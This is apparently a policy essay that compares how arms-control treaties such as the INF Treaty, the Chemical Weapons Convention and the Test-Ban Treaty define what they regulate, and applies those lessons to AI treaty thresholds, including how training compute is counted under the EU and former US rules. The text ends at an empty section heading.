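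The dispute that ended the INF Treaty concerned a Russian cruise missile, the 9M729. The treaty allowed Russia to test a missile meant for ships or aircraft at any range from a fixed launcher on land. According to the US account in ODNI's *Director of National Intelligence Daniel Coats on Russia's INF Treaty Violation*, Russia flew the 9M729 well beyond 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, then less than 500 kilometres from a mobile one, and the tests together gave it a mobile land-based missile with a range the treaty banned. Russia put the maximum range at 480 kilometres, as AFP's *Russia says range of disputed missile is allowed under INF treaty* (2019) reported. Both governments accepted the 500-kilometre line but disagreed about the missile's range, and the United States left the treaty in August 2019.

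The treaty's scope had become more outdated than its numerical limits. It never bound China, and it did not cover missiles launched from ships or aircraft. American designers had also kept just within its range limit. Liang (2025), in *Russia Cancels Intermediate-Range Missile Moratorium*, notes that a new US Army missile was originally designed for a maximum range of 499 kilometres and flew further in a 2021 test, when the treaty no longer applied.

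The Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), an informal arrangement that now has 35 members, sets its main limit by payload and range. Since 1987 its members have agreed to refuse, in nearly all cases, to export missiles or drones that can carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres. A simple nuclear warhead weighs roughly 500 kilograms. The MTCR's *Equipment, Software and Technology Annex* (2024) makes range harder to understate by requiring governments to assume full tanks, no wind and the most favourable flight path, and to account for the extra range a missile gains with a lighter load. Each exporting government does its own calculation. Russia advertises the export version of its Iskander missile at 280 kilometres and 480 kilograms, just under both limits.

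Members later added looser controls on missiles with the same range and any payload, because chemical and biological weapons can weigh much less than nuclear ones, according to the MTCR handbook's *Other Rocket and UAV Systems*. Large drones caused more trouble because the annex counts a drone's range one way, as if it were a cruise missile, which puts the reusable American Reaper in the most restricted class. The annex's numbers have stayed the same, but the United States, the largest exporter, no longer applies them to drones as written. In 2020 it announced that it would treat some drones slower than 800 kilometres per hour more leniently. In September 2025 it decided to review drone exports as it reviews those of fighter jets, which opened the way for Saudi Arabia to buy more than 100 Reapers, according to Reuters (2025).

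### Purpose, with a list beside it

No measurement usefully separates biological weapons from peaceful material, because the same few grams of anthrax bacteria can serve vaccine research or start a weapons programme. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 therefore bans biological agents and toxins in types or quantities that have no peaceful justification. Because it names no organisms, it covers a pathogen built from synthetic DNA just as it covers anthrax, and its definition is still largely up to date.

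The convention had no inspectors, though. The Soviet Union signed it and then ran the largest biological weapons programme in history. The programme was plainly illegal and did not rely on any loophole. When anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed more than 60 people, Soviet officials blamed bad meat, and Russia admitted the truth only in 1992. Talks on adding an inspection system collapsed in 2001.

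The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 combines a test of purpose with lists. Under its general purpose criterion, every toxic chemical is a chemical weapon unless someone holds it for a permitted purpose, in a type and quantity that fit that purpose. Permitted purposes include industry, medicine, protection against chemical weapons and law enforcement. Three lists of chemicals, called schedules, determine what companies must report and where inspectors go. The convention expressly provides that the schedules do not define chemical weapons. All four chemicals below are illegal as weapons, but inspectors treat them very differently.

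| Chemical | Ordinary use | Schedule | Routine checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarin | Almost none outside research and protection | 1 | A country may hold at most one tonne of all Schedule 1 chemicals together, and inspectors visit the few sites that make them |
| Thiodiglycol, an ingredient of mustard gas | Inks and dyes | 2 | Plants report above 1 tonne a year and may face inspection above 10 |
| Phosgene | Plastics | 3 | Plants report above 30 tonnes a year and may face inspection above 200 |
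| Chlorine | Water treatment | None | None |

The ban and the lists are separate, so a mistake in one need not undermine the other. The drafters left chlorine off the schedules because routinely inspecting every chlorine plant would waste a huge amount of effort. Syrian forces still broke the convention when they dropped chlorine on towns during the civil war. A newly invented nerve agent is likewise illegal from the first day, although plants need not report it until the parties add it to a schedule. Any party that suspects a violation involving unlisted chemicals can demand a short-notice inspection, but none did in the convention's first 25 years.

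Disputes have centred on the permitted purposes. In 2002 Russian forces pumped an anaesthetic gas into a Moscow theatre to end a siege, and well over 100 hostages died. Governments argued until 2021 over whether using such gases counts as law enforcement. That year the parties' annual conference decided that using them in aerosol form does not, by 85 votes to 10 with 33 abstentions. By 2023 the parties had destroyed every chemical weapon stockpile they had declared. Syria's attacks show that declarations can be incomplete, but no other treaty described here has applied a broad definition as successfully across a large civilian industry.

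### Exceptions and design

The Convention on Cluster Munitions, which states adopted in 2008, starts broadly. It covers any conventional munition designed to scatter explosive submunitions that weigh less than 20 kilograms each. It then excludes munitions that release only smoke, flares or electronic effects, and those made exclusively for air defence. It also excludes a weapon that meets all of these conditions:

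- it contains fewer than ten explosive submunitions
- each submunition weighs more than four kilograms
- each is designed to detect and engage a single target
- each has an electronic self-destruction mechanism
- each also has an electronic feature that deactivates it

Anyone with the technical documents can check these points. An alternative was to exempt weapons whose submunitions rarely fail to explode, but the 2006 war in Lebanon had weakened the case for this. Israel's M85 bomblets, which had a self-destruct device, reportedly failed about 1 percent of the time in proving-ground tests, but the charity Norwegian People's Aid estimated that around 10 percent failed in Lebanon.

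The exceptions also suited some of the negotiating governments. Germany, France and Sweden had artillery shells that each carried two sensor-guided submunitions, and these shells stayed legal. Each submunition searches for a vehicle and fires at it on its own, which is close to what the autonomous weapons talks later tried to describe. The definition has needed no revision, but the United States, Russia and China never joined the treaty, and Lithuania left in 2025 over the threat from Russia.

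The CCW's 1995 protocol on blinding lasers uses design as its test, prohibiting laser weapons "specifically designed" to blind people permanently, whether that is their only combat function or one of several. It defines blindness numerically, as vision worse than 20/200 with both eyes. It does not cover accidental blinding by a rangefinder or by a laser aimed at enemy optics. The protocol has no inspectors, so evidence of purpose has to come from design documents, advertising or use. Armies still use lasers that dazzle temporarily, and some of these can damage eyes at close range. No army has openly adopted permanent blinding as a method of war, though the ban came before many had invested in it.

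The MTCR's annex distinguishes three such phrases. Something "specially designed" for missiles has no other function. Something "designed or modified" for missiles suits them but may have other uses. Something "capable of" use in a missile only has to be suitable, even if nobody designed it for missiles. The laser protocol falls between the first two, because blinding need only be one of the weapon's combat functions. The description of autonomous weapons that states agreed in September 2026 uses "capable", the broadest of the three.

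### What carries over to AI

A treaty limited to AI models "specifically designed" to help make pathogens would miss most of the worrying ones, because developers train general-purpose models for many tasks and the models learn dangerous knowledge in the process. The wording "capable of" would cover those models, but also many that give only trivial help, so someone would have to test how much each model helps and decide how much is too much.

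The chemical convention's arrangement looks the most useful because, like AI, chemicals are a large commercial industry whose products are mostly harmless. An AI treaty could prohibit developing or supplying any model for mass-casualty weapons, and separately require companies to report training runs above a compute threshold. A small model built for such weapons would then be illegal even if nobody had inspected it. However, models have no equivalent of the quantities from which chemical inspectors can often infer purpose, such as a tonne of sarin. The same model can help both a medical student and a poisoner, and anyone who has the file can easily copy it. The purpose test would therefore work better for judging what developers and users do than for deciding which models a treaty covers.

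A limit on training compute would probably age much faster than the naval limits did. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose to ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and monitor those above 10^22, but they acknowledge that models trained with the same compute become rapidly more capable over time. Warships improved too, but no navy could fit a battleship's power into a 10,000-ton cruiser. A compute limit would also be harder to check than a nuclear test limit, because an explosion sends waves to stations around the world, while a training run sends no such signal across a border. Scher and colleagues would have governments locate the specialised chips and monitor how their owners use them.

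An AI treaty with a numerical limit would need a counting rule as explicit as the naval definition of displacement, and probably an allowance for small errors like the one in the test ban. Its drafters should also expect developers to aim just below the limit, as the designers of torpedo boats and missiles did. These provisions would not stop a government from leaving the treaty, since Japan and the United States both left agreements whose numbers were clear.

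## Treaties that left a central term undefined

Several major treaties do not define what they regulate. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) does not define a nuclear explosion, the Outer Space Treaty does not define where space begins, and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) does not define a nuclear weapon. The negotiators knew about these gaps when they signed.

### Constructive ambiguity

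Many writers credit Henry Kissinger with the phrase "constructive ambiguity", which means wording left open on purpose. The Nixon Foundation, drawing on the negotiation scholar James Sebenius, describes how keen Kissinger was to craft such language. In the Shanghai Communiqué of 1972, for example, the United States acknowledged that Chinese on both sides of the Taiwan Strait maintained there was one China, and said it did not challenge that position. Beijing could present this as acceptance, while Washington could answer that it had only reported what others believed.

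Troitskiy argues in *When is 'Enough' Enough?* that unclear wording on an important point can help parties close a deal, and cites the Minsk agreements on eastern Ukraine as one case. Those agreements also show the danger of such wording, since Ukraine and Russia disagreed about whether local elections or Ukrainian control of the border should come first, and full-scale war followed in 2022. YaleGlobal's *Leveraging Ambiguity in Foreign Relations* adds that ambiguity is most useful when the parties agree to use it.

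Negotiators can leave open what a treaty covers, what it requires, or whether it is binding. If its coverage is open, as with outer space, a government may not know whether it has a duty in a particular case. If its requirements are open, a government knows that it has a duty but not how much it must do. The NPT obliges its parties to "pursue negotiations in good faith" on disarmament, for example, but doesn't say when they must finish. If its legal status is open, as in the autonomous weapons talks, nobody can yet say whether ignoring the text would break the law.

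### Precision, obligation and delegation

*The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000) separates three properties of international rules. Obligation is how strongly a rule binds, precision is how clearly it states what it requires, and delegation is how much power outsiders such as courts have to interpret and apply it. Each can vary independently. For example, the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water is binding and quite precise but delegates almost nothing.

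Abbott and colleagues' most useful example for AI is the competition law of the European Economic Community, because it binds companies. The 1957 treaty named some forbidden conduct, such as agreements to fix prices. Its drafters could not foresee every harmful arrangement, so they added a general ban on agreements that distort competition. That phrase is very vague, but the European Commission and the European courts gave it a detailed meaning over the years. Abbott and colleagues count such a regime as almost equal to one with precise rules. They observe that where no such bodies exist, the governments that a vague rule is meant to restrain usually interpret it themselves.

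Governments can also use precise definitions to restrict an international body's power. At the 1998 conference that created the International Criminal Court, the United States pressed for exact definitions of each crime to limit what the judges could decide. Governments that distrust a future AI agency might ask for exact thresholds for the same reason.

The political scientist Barbara Koremenos argues that states unsure how an agreement will turn out tend to build in flexibility through fixed durations, renegotiation or escape clauses. These devices can be precise, so uncertainty about the future does not always favour vague wording. The NPT's parties gave it an initial term of 25 years, then extended it indefinitely in 1995. An AI treaty could similarly contain an exact compute threshold that expires after two years.

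An undefined term still has a legal meaning. Under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, interpreters start with the ordinary meaning of the words, read in context and in light of the treaty's purpose. They also consider any later agreement between the parties and their consistent practice, and can consult the negotiating record if the meaning is still unclear. These rules help most when somebody has authority to apply them, but under the test ban each party determines for itself whether others comply, as President Clinton told senators in the U.S. Senate's *Comprehensive Nuclear Test-Ban Treaty* (1997).

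### What counts as a nuclear explosion

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) of 1996 prohibits "any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion" but does not define "nuclear explosion". According to the official US analysis in the Federation of American Scientists' *Article I*, the United States decided at the outset not to seek a definition because it thought one was unnecessary and probably problematic. Weapons laboratories release nuclear energy in many ways that the United States wanted to keep, including pulsed reactors and laser fusion, and a technical definition would have reopened the argument over each of them.

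The negotiators did settle the main question of whether to allow very small tests. UNIDIR's *Unfinished Business*, a history of the negotiations, records that in 1995 France and Britain withdrew a proposal to exempt safety tests, and the United States and France committed to "zero yield".

Zero yield cannot mean that no nuclear energy is released. When a plutonium atom splits, it releases neutrons that can split other atoms. The reaction is subcritical and dies out if each fission causes fewer than one further fission on average, and it is supercritical and grows if each causes more than one. According to Rusten (2026), in *Preserving the Moratorium on Explosive Nuclear Weapons Testing*, the negotiators agreed that the treaty bans a "self-sustaining, supercritical chain reaction of any kind". The treaty's text does not include this understanding.

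The understanding is clear for bombs but less clear for borderline cases. In December 2022 a US laser facility released about 3 megajoules from a fusion pellet, roughly the energy of 0.75 kilograms of TNT. A bomb test with the same yield would break the treaty, but the United States regards such fusion experiments as lawful. It relies on its 1975 statement that tiny pellets are not nuclear explosive devices if a vessel safely contains the energy they release.

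American opponents of the treaty long argued that zero yield had no agreed definition and that Russia followed a looser standard. The Federation of American Scientists' *CTBT ratification and fact-twisting arguments* rejected this, citing Russian officials' public statements. Successive US governments have still accused Russia of conducting supercritical experiments. In February 2026 the United States also accused China of conducting an explosive test at Lop Nur on 22 June 2020, allegedly in a large underground cavity that muffled the seismic waves.

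Liang (2026), in *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*, reports that the treaty's monitoring network recorded two events 12 seconds apart that day. Both were far smaller than the explosions the network can identify, which are those of about 500 tons of TNT or more. NORSAR, a Norwegian seismology foundation, could neither confirm nor refute the U.S. accusation. The muffling technique makes such disputes hard to settle because it can reduce a test's apparent yield in hard rock by a factor of 20 to 40. A 300-ton test might then look like one of 8 to 15 tons.

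A written definition would probably not have prevented this dispute. The United States alleged that China hid the test because China knew the treaty banned it, and China called the accusation groundless. Neither government defended a small explosion as lawful. Rusten recommends private talks on how the United States, Russia and China each interpret their promises not to test, so some difference in meaning may remain. But the larger problem is evidence, which on-site inspections could help provide. Rusten suggests neutron detectors that would show whether an experiment produced a self-sustaining chain reaction. The treaty allows inspections only after it enters into force, and nine of the 44 states that must ratify it first have not done so.

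The standard has since come under more strain. RFE/RL reported in 2026 that the United States would not keep to strict zero yield if others did not. As of October, according to the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026), nobody had independently confirmed the accusations against Russia and China. That month, *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* (Atwood and Winkie, 2026) reported that the United States was pressing China for mutual visits. In November, about 250 experts from more than 60 countries took part in an inspection exercise in Namibia, according to Kommersant's *Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям* (2026).

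Leaving out the definition let negotiators avoid a technical fight as they tried to finish the treaty in 1996. The treaty now has 188 signatories, and since 1998 only North Korea is definitely known to have carried out a nuclear test. But if one government questions another's standard, the treaty has no text to settle the point.

### Where space begins

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids countries to claim territory in space or put nuclear weapons in orbit, but it does not say at what altitude space begins. The law changes at that boundary, because the air above a country belongs to that country. A UN committee has discussed where to set it since the 1960s. Some organisations use 100 kilometres, and the US armed forces have awarded astronaut wings from 50 miles, about 80 kilometres.

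The lack of a defined boundary between airspace and outer space has caused little trouble because few vehicles spend time at the altitudes where it might lie. Aircraft and balloons stay below roughly 50 kilometres, and satellites cannot stay in orbit much below 150. Because the boundary was left undefined, governments could agree on important rules before they knew which altitudes would matter commercially or militarily.

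Some governments tried to exploit the lack of a definition. In 1976 a group of equatorial countries claimed the orbit 36,000 kilometres above them, where communications satellites stay over one point on the ground, and argued that no valid definition placed it in outer space. Other countries ignored the claim because nobody else understood "outer space" that way. The Soviet Union had more success with the phrase "in orbit". In the late 1960s it tested a missile designed to send a warhead round the Earth but bring it down before it completed an orbit. The US defence secretary accepted that this would not violate the treaty.

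### What counts as a nuclear weapon

The NPT of 1968 defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had built and exploded a nuclear device before 1967, but it does not define a nuclear weapon. A detailed definition might have given away design information, and it would have shown governments how much of a bomb they could lawfully build. Latin American states defined the term in their 1967 nuclear-weapon-free zone treaty, but Argentina and Brazil still argued that the treaty allowed "peaceful" nuclear explosions.

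The Non-Proliferation Treaty does not define "nuclear weapon", but this has been tolerable largely because inspectors measure nuclear material and do not have to decide what a weapon is. The International Atomic Energy Agency, for example, uses 8 kilograms of plutonium as a threshold in planning inspections, because at that amount it cannot rule out a bomb.

The treaty also bans the "manufacture" of nuclear weapons without saying when manufacture begins, and this gap has caused more trouble. A country can enrich uranium and master most of the skills needed to build a weapon while claiming a civilian purpose. Iran enriched uranium to 60 percent, close to weapons grade, and maintained that its programme was peaceful, a dispute inspectors could not settle by measuring the uranium.

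### Resolution 242

After the war of June 1967, the UN Security Council called for Israeli forces to withdraw "from territories occupied in the recent conflict". Israel argued that the absence of "the" before "territories" meant it could keep some of the land. Arab governments pointed to the resolution's preamble, which calls acquiring territory by war inadmissible, and to the French text, whose *des territoires* can mean "from the territories". The British drafters had resisted requests to add the word "all".

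The resolution was ambiguous about what Israel had to do, since everyone knew which land it had captured. That ambiguity made possible a unanimous vote and a text that both sides could cite in later talks. Israel and Egypt made peace in 1979, and Israel left the whole of Sinai. But the resolution did not settle the future of the West Bank or the Golan Heights, and nearly sixty years later governments still argue over what it requires there. In 2024 the International Court of Justice advised that Israel's continued presence in the occupied Palestinian territory was unlawful. The opinion was not binding, and Israel rejected it.

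### When open terms have worked

These treaties suggest that an undefined term works better when the parties share a core meaning, some body can settle doubtful cases, and nobody gains much by exploiting the ambiguity.

| Open term | Shared core meaning | Body that settles doubtful cases | Gain from exploiting the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distorting competition (EEC) | Price-fixing and similar deals | Commission and courts | Large |
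| Outer space | Satellites in orbit | None | Small so far |
| Nuclear weapon (NPT) | Bombs and warheads | Inspectors, but only for nuclear material | Large for a state close to a bomb |
| Nuclear explosion (CTBT) | Supercritical chain reaction | None | Limited for the smallest tests |
| Territories (Resolution 242) | Some withdrawal | None with binding power | Very large |

The two terms that caused the least trouble each failed to meet one condition. Companies could profit greatly from loopholes in European competition law, but courts could close them. No court could interpret "outer space", but there was little to gain from the ambiguity between 50 and 150 kilometres. A shared core may therefore be enough if either of the other conditions also holds. Resolution 242 met neither, and its shared core was thin. Five cases cannot prove this, particularly since the outer space gap might become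 valuable if companies start flying regularly at those altitudes.

The test ban is an intermediate case. Liang cites a 2012 US National Academies report finding that tests just above the supercritical line would help mainly with safety and a few simple designs. Larger hidden tests would be more useful but plainly illegal under the shared meaning.

### An undefined frontier

Governments would probably agree that a treaty on "the most capable general-purpose AI models" covered the leading companies' top models, but they would agree much less about a model six months behind or one that excels only at biology. AI has no threshold comparable to the point at which a chain reaction begins to grow. No international body yet has authority to decide doubtful cases, and a government could spare its companies expensive duties in a strategic race by reading the term narrowly. If the treaty imposed heavy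 duties, the undefined term would be more like "territories" than "outer space".

How much a company gains by exploiting an undefined term, however, depends on what the treaty requires. If governments only had to report their leading models, a company would gain little by staying outside the treaty, and an undefined term might work well enough. If the treaty could stop a training run, companies would have more reason to use the same term to evade it.

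Undefined terms create a difficulty for private companies that was minor in the arms treaties. A government can often tolerate an unclear obligation because it interprets the obligation itself, but a company needs to know what its regulator will demand. One country might apply the treaty to the three best models in the world, and another to every model within a year of the best. If the sixth-best model was within a year of the best, its developer would have duties only in the second country, although both governments had accepted the same text.

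European competition law shows that companies can operate under an open-ended legal standard if they can find out in advance whether their plans comply. From 1962 they could notify an agreement to the European Commission and ask whether it was lawful. The Commission received tens of thousands of notifications, far more than it could handle, and increasingly relied on exemptions for whole categories of agreement. An AI agency would have far fewer developers to advise, but it would have to answer within weeks, before a company committed its computing budget.

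The best argument for leaving the term undefined is that developers can design systems to fall just outside any exact limit, as happened with the treaty cruisers and the 499-kilometre missile. If the test ban had allowed explosions of up to a kilogram of TNT, weapons laboratories would have designed experiments to use the full kilogram. But negotiators could leave a number out of that treaty because weapons scientists everywhere understood the physics and so had the same idea of what was banned. A developer trying in good faith to obey a treaty on "frontier AI" would have no such shared understanding to rely on.

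Critics of undefined terms can argue that a term each government interprets for itself restrains only the governments that already wish to comply. This objection is partly answered by the fact that precise limits also cause disputes. The United States and the Soviet Union quarrelled for years over a limit of exactly 150 kilotons on nuclear tests. But that dispute was about measurement, which seismologists could improve. Better measurement could not have resolved the disagreement between Israel and its neighbours over how much territory the Security Council meant in Resolution 242.

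## How training compute is counted and where the legal numbers came from

A compute threshold classifies models as "frontier" by the amount of compute used to train them, but two people can calculate that amount differently. As late as 2024, Heim and Koessler found no standard method for measuring training compute. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) set out the most detailed official method so far.

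### Two ways to count

A language model consists largely of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. It learns from text split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, the model makes a prediction, which takes about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition). The training software then works backwards through the model to find out how each parameter should change, which takes about four more. The total is therefore roughly

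C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens.

Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model makes a good example because the company published the necessary figures. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), it has 405 billion parameters and trained on 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

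Meta reports the same total. Applying the formula takes more care with mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on training data, counts only the active parameters. Suppose a model has 1 trillion parameters, uses 50 billion of them for each token and trains on 20 trillion tokens. Counting the active parameters gives 6 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the EU's threshold of 10^25. Counting all of them gives 1.2 × 10^26, which is above even the former US threshold of 10^26.

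The second method starts from the hardware:

C = number of chips × seconds of use × peak speed × utilization

Utilization is the share of a chip's peak speed that training actually achieves. It is well below 100 percent because chips spend time waiting for data and for each other. Meta's model card, reproduced in Microsoft Azure's *Meta Llama 3.1 70B*, gives 30.84 million chip-hours for the 405-billion-parameter model. Meta used H100 chips, whose peak speed NVIDIA gives as 989 trillion operations per second in the number format Meta used, and reported utilization of 38 to 43 percent. At 41 percent, the result is

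(30.84 × 10^6 × 3,600) × (989 × 10^12) × 0.41 ≈ 4.5 × 10^25 FLOP

This is almost a fifth more than the first method gave, partly because the factor of six leaves out the computation that relates tokens to one another, which adds about 9 percent by NVIDIA's figures for this model. The chip-hours probably also include time lost to breakdowns, since Meta counted 466 interruptions in 54 days.

The choice of method can determine which side of a threshold a model falls on. Meta trained its 70-billion-parameter model on about 15 trillion tokens, so the formula gives 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. The training took 7 million chip-hours, which at 41 percent utilization would come to just over 10^25 FLOP. Actual utilization may have been lower, which would bring the two results closer.

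The hardware method would help treaty inspectors because they could count chips and hours without learning how a company designs its models. But without the utilization figure, they could calculate only the maximum compute the chips could have delivered. For Meta's largest model, that maximum is 1.1 × 10^26 operations, nearly three times the total Meta reported.

Drafters also have to decide which operations count. An H100 performs about twice as many operations per second when it uses less precise numbers, but the Commission counts every floating-point operation equally, whatever its precision. The US order also counted integer operations, while the EU's AI Act mentions only floating-point ones. Heim and Koessler advised the EU to write just "operations", in case developers later train models with a different kind of arithmetic.

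### What belongs in the total

Developers first pre-train a model on a very large body of data. They then fine-tune it on selected examples and often apply reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the software reinforces whatever led to good results. Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pre-training compute, because the evidence linking compute to performance came from that stage, fine-tuning usually added only about 1 percent more compute, and recounting for every fine-tuned version would be a heavy burden. They acknowledged that later improvements could raise performance as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would, but wanted capability tests to detect those gains.

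Under the European Commission's guidelines, by contrast, developers should generally count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities when they check the total against the 10^25 threshold.

| Activity | Counts towards 10^25? |
|---|---|
| Pre-training and fine-tuning | Yes |
| Reinforcement learning | Yes, because it changes the parameters, but not the training of a separate model that scores the attempts |
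| Generating synthetic (machine-made) training data | Yes if the data is private, no if it is public |
| Training other models whose parameters the developer merges into the new one | Yes |
| Training a larger model from which the new one learns (distillation) | No |
| Safety tests and other evaluations | No |
| Failed experiments and exploratory research | No |

Some of these distinctions are narrow. If a developer generates 100 synthetic examples and trains on the best 10, it must count the compute used to generate all 100. If the experiment fails and the developer discards the results, it counts none of that compute, because only the researchers learned from it. By the same reasoning, a pre-training run that a company abandons would not count toward the next model's total, however much compute it used.

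Distillation is the most consequential exclusion. Suppose a company has a model with 1 trillion active parameters that took 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train, and uses it to write 500 billion tokens of private training text. Generating each token takes only the two forward operations per parameter, so the text takes 10^24 FLOP. The company then trains a 50-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens, including the new text, for another 3 × 10^24 FLOP. The smaller model's official total is 4 × 10^24 FLOP, less than half the EU threshold, because it excludes the training of the larger model, which is 50 times above the threshold. Including that training would create the opposite problem, since even a tiny model for a phone could then have a frontier-sized total.

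*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) points out that neither the EU nor the US threshold counted inference compute, the computation a finished model uses when it answers or acts.

The Commission accepts estimates that are accurate to within 30 percent, so a developer that reports 9 × 10^24 in good faith may have used 1.17 × 10^25, which is over the threshold. This margin is much narrower than the factor of two in the nuclear test ban dispute. Heim and Koessler thought the exact method mattered little because the compute used for leading models was growing about fourfold a year. At that rate, compute grows 30 percent in about ten weeks. Their view is reasonable if crossing the threshold means filling in a report, but if it meant cancelling a project, companies and governments would have reason to dispute every row of the table.

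### When two versions are one model

Companies release many versions of a model, so a per-model compute threshold needs a rule for which versions count as the same model. The European Commission counts from the start of the large pre-training run and treats everything the same company later does to the model as part of that model. A chat version and a coding version that a company builds from one pre-training run are thus a single model, and the compute for later upgrades is added to its total. A model could therefore cross the 10^25 threshold after its release, so the Commission asks developers below it to keep monitoring their totals.

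A company that modifies another company's model becomes responsible as a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the original's training compute. For Meta's largest model, a third would be about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP. If the modifying company neither knows nor can estimate the original figure, it uses a third of the relevant legal threshold instead. The Commission chose a relative limit because training on the same extra data takes more compute for a large model than for a small one. In 2025 it expected few modifications to reach the limit. Read literally, the rule would let several companies in a row each add 30 percent without any of them becoming responsible for the result.

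The guidelines also use a much lower threshold, 10^23 FLOP, to decide whether a model is general-purpose. A model normally qualifies if it exceeds that amount and can generate language, or images or video from text. For this threshold, developers count only the compute that directly changes the parameters. The Commission took the number from models with about a billion parameters, the size the AI Act mentions, but size and compute are only loosely related. In the Commission's own examples, a model with 3.8 billion parameters used 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP and falls below the threshold, while one with 600 million parameters used 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP and exceeds it, because it trained on about eleven times as many tokens.

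The 10^23 FLOP threshold is only indicative. A model that only transcribes speech is not general-purpose even at 10^24 FLOP, while an unusually versatile model below the threshold can be. The Commission first proposed a lower threshold but raised it because the models between the two values were academic and non-profit research projects. When the guidelines came out, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI models, had still identified at least 201 models above the higher threshold, according to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

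### Where 10^26 and 10^25 came from

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 introduced the US threshold, requiring companies to report any model trained with more than 10^26 operations (Federal Register, 2023). This threshold was to apply until the Secretary of Commerce defined which models were covered, a definition the Secretary had to update regularly. Companies had to tell the government about their training plans, how they protected the finished model against theft, and the results of safety tests. The order did not ban any model or require a license for one.

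The reporting section gives no reason for setting the threshold at 10^26. Anderljung and colleagues had considered the same number three months earlier, but officials may not have taken it from them. Heim and Koessler describe the threshold as designed for future models, and as of July 2024 no developer had officially reported reaching it. Outside estimates put GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra, which were among the strongest models when the order came out or soon after, below the threshold. Meta's largest Llama model was also below it.

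The order set a lower threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. One model had crossed it by July 2024, according to an outside estimate. Heim and Koessler were unsure whether this threshold made sense, because there was little evidence that more compute reliably made biological models more capable, and because many more organisations could afford training on that scale.

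Owners of computing clusters that could perform 10^20 operations per second also had to report. That figure is a rate, so it is not directly comparable to 10^26, which is a total. Reaching that rate takes about 100,000 H100 chips, six times as many as Meta used for its largest model. At 40 percent utilization, such a cluster would reach 10^26 operations in about a month.

President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. A later one, US order 14409 of 2026, uses classified tests of hacking ability to identify frontier models, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* explains.

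The EU settled on a threshold of 10^25 in the final negotiations on the AI Act in December 2023. The European Commission has since said that the threshold was meant to capture the most advanced models, and that training a model at that level cost tens of millions of euros. However, Commission officials said at the time that the negotiators had not discussed whether particular models such as GPT-4 would be covered, according to Techcom's *EU says incoming rules for general purpose AIs can evolve over time*.

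The EU threshold was close to the frontier at the time. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) lists training compute of 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP for GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020, and 2.5 × 10^24 for Google's PaLM, from 2022, both below the threshold. By July 2024 one developer, Inflection, had officially reported a model above it, and estimates put GPT-4, Gemini Ultra and perhaps a handful of others above it too. Training compute was then growing fast enough to cover the tenfold gap between the EU and US thresholds in about 20 months.

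A model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations is presumed to have capabilities that match those of the most advanced models. Its developer can try to show the Commission otherwise, but the duties apply while the Commission decides. The Commission can also designate models below the threshold.

### The case for a first filter

Heim and Koessler defended these thresholds in 2024 partly because companies can estimate training compute in advance, since they have to reserve chips and money before a large training run. The EU rules make use of this by requiring developers to estimate the total before pre-training and to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will exceed the threshold.

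They also thought the measure was hard to cheat. A developer could adjust a model to score badly on a particular test without making it much weaker, but using less compute with the same methods generally produces a less capable model. Large runs are also difficult to conceal. The 16,384 chips that Meta used together draw more than 11 megawatts, and a cloud company can record how much computing a customer uses without seeing the customer's data or model design. But private companies hold this evidence, so a foreign government would need a treaty right to see it.

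The third advantage was that the cost of compute keeps most start-ups and university groups below such thresholds. Heim and Koessler estimated that renting the chips to train a model would cost about $7 million at 10^25 operations and $70 million at 10^26, assuming a rental price they called rather optimistic. But the amount of compute a dollar buys was doubling roughly every two years, so a fixed threshold would gradually cover smaller developers.

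Heim and Koessler wanted crossing a compute threshold only to trigger further scrutiny, because compute is an indirect measure of risk. Models trained with more compute tend to predict their training data better, models that predict better tend to be more capable, and more capable models tend to pose more risk, but each of these links is imperfect. Under their proposal, a company that had tightened its security because its model crossed the threshold could relax it if testing showed that the model was safe. They compared the threshold to the one in the EU's law on online platforms, which requires services with at least 45 million monthly users to assess their risks, although smaller services can also do harm.

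The researcher Sara Hooker argued in 2024 that the link between compute and risk was unstable and that thresholds might soon be obsolete. Responding to this objection, Heim and Koessler agreed that the link could weaken but expected this to happen gradually, leaving regulators time to adjust the numbers or add other measures.

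## Whether training compute still picks out the most capable models

In 2024, Heim and Koessler expected the link between training compute and capability to weaken gradually. Measurements since then, which test this only partly, show that the companies with the most computing power still build the strongest models. But other developers now come close to their results within months, sometimes with a tenth of the compute or less.

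### How many models each threshold catches

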